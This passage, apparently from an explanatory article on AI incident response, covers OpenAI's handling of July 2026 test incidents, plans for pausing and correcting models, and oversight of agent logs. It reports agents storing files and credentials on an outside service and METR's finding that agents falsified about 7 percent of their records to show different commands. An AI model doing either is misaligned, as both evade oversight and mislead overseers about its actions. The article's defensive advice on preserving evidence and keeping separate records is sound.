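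During OpenAI's response in July, responders copied the files that agents had stored on an outside service before removing them. In the copies, they found the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' investigations. If they had deleted the files without copying them, they would have removed a danger but might have spent much longer looking for its cause. They also had to wipe and rebuild compromised machines, and they lost anything they had not copied from them.

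Plans for AI incidents have only recently begun to cover such cases. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed that developers prepare a range of responses in advance, from restricting particular users to shutting a model down completely. They focused mainly on models already in public use, whereas the July 2026 incidents happened in tests. OpenAI's new plan covers misbehaviour during training and testing as well. It specifies which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

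Saving the records is not enough if the failing system can edit them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated, making it look as though they had run different commands. The changes were small, and a company can guard against them by keeping a second set of records that agents can't reach. In the shop, the operator should get the bank's list of payments as well as the agent's own log.
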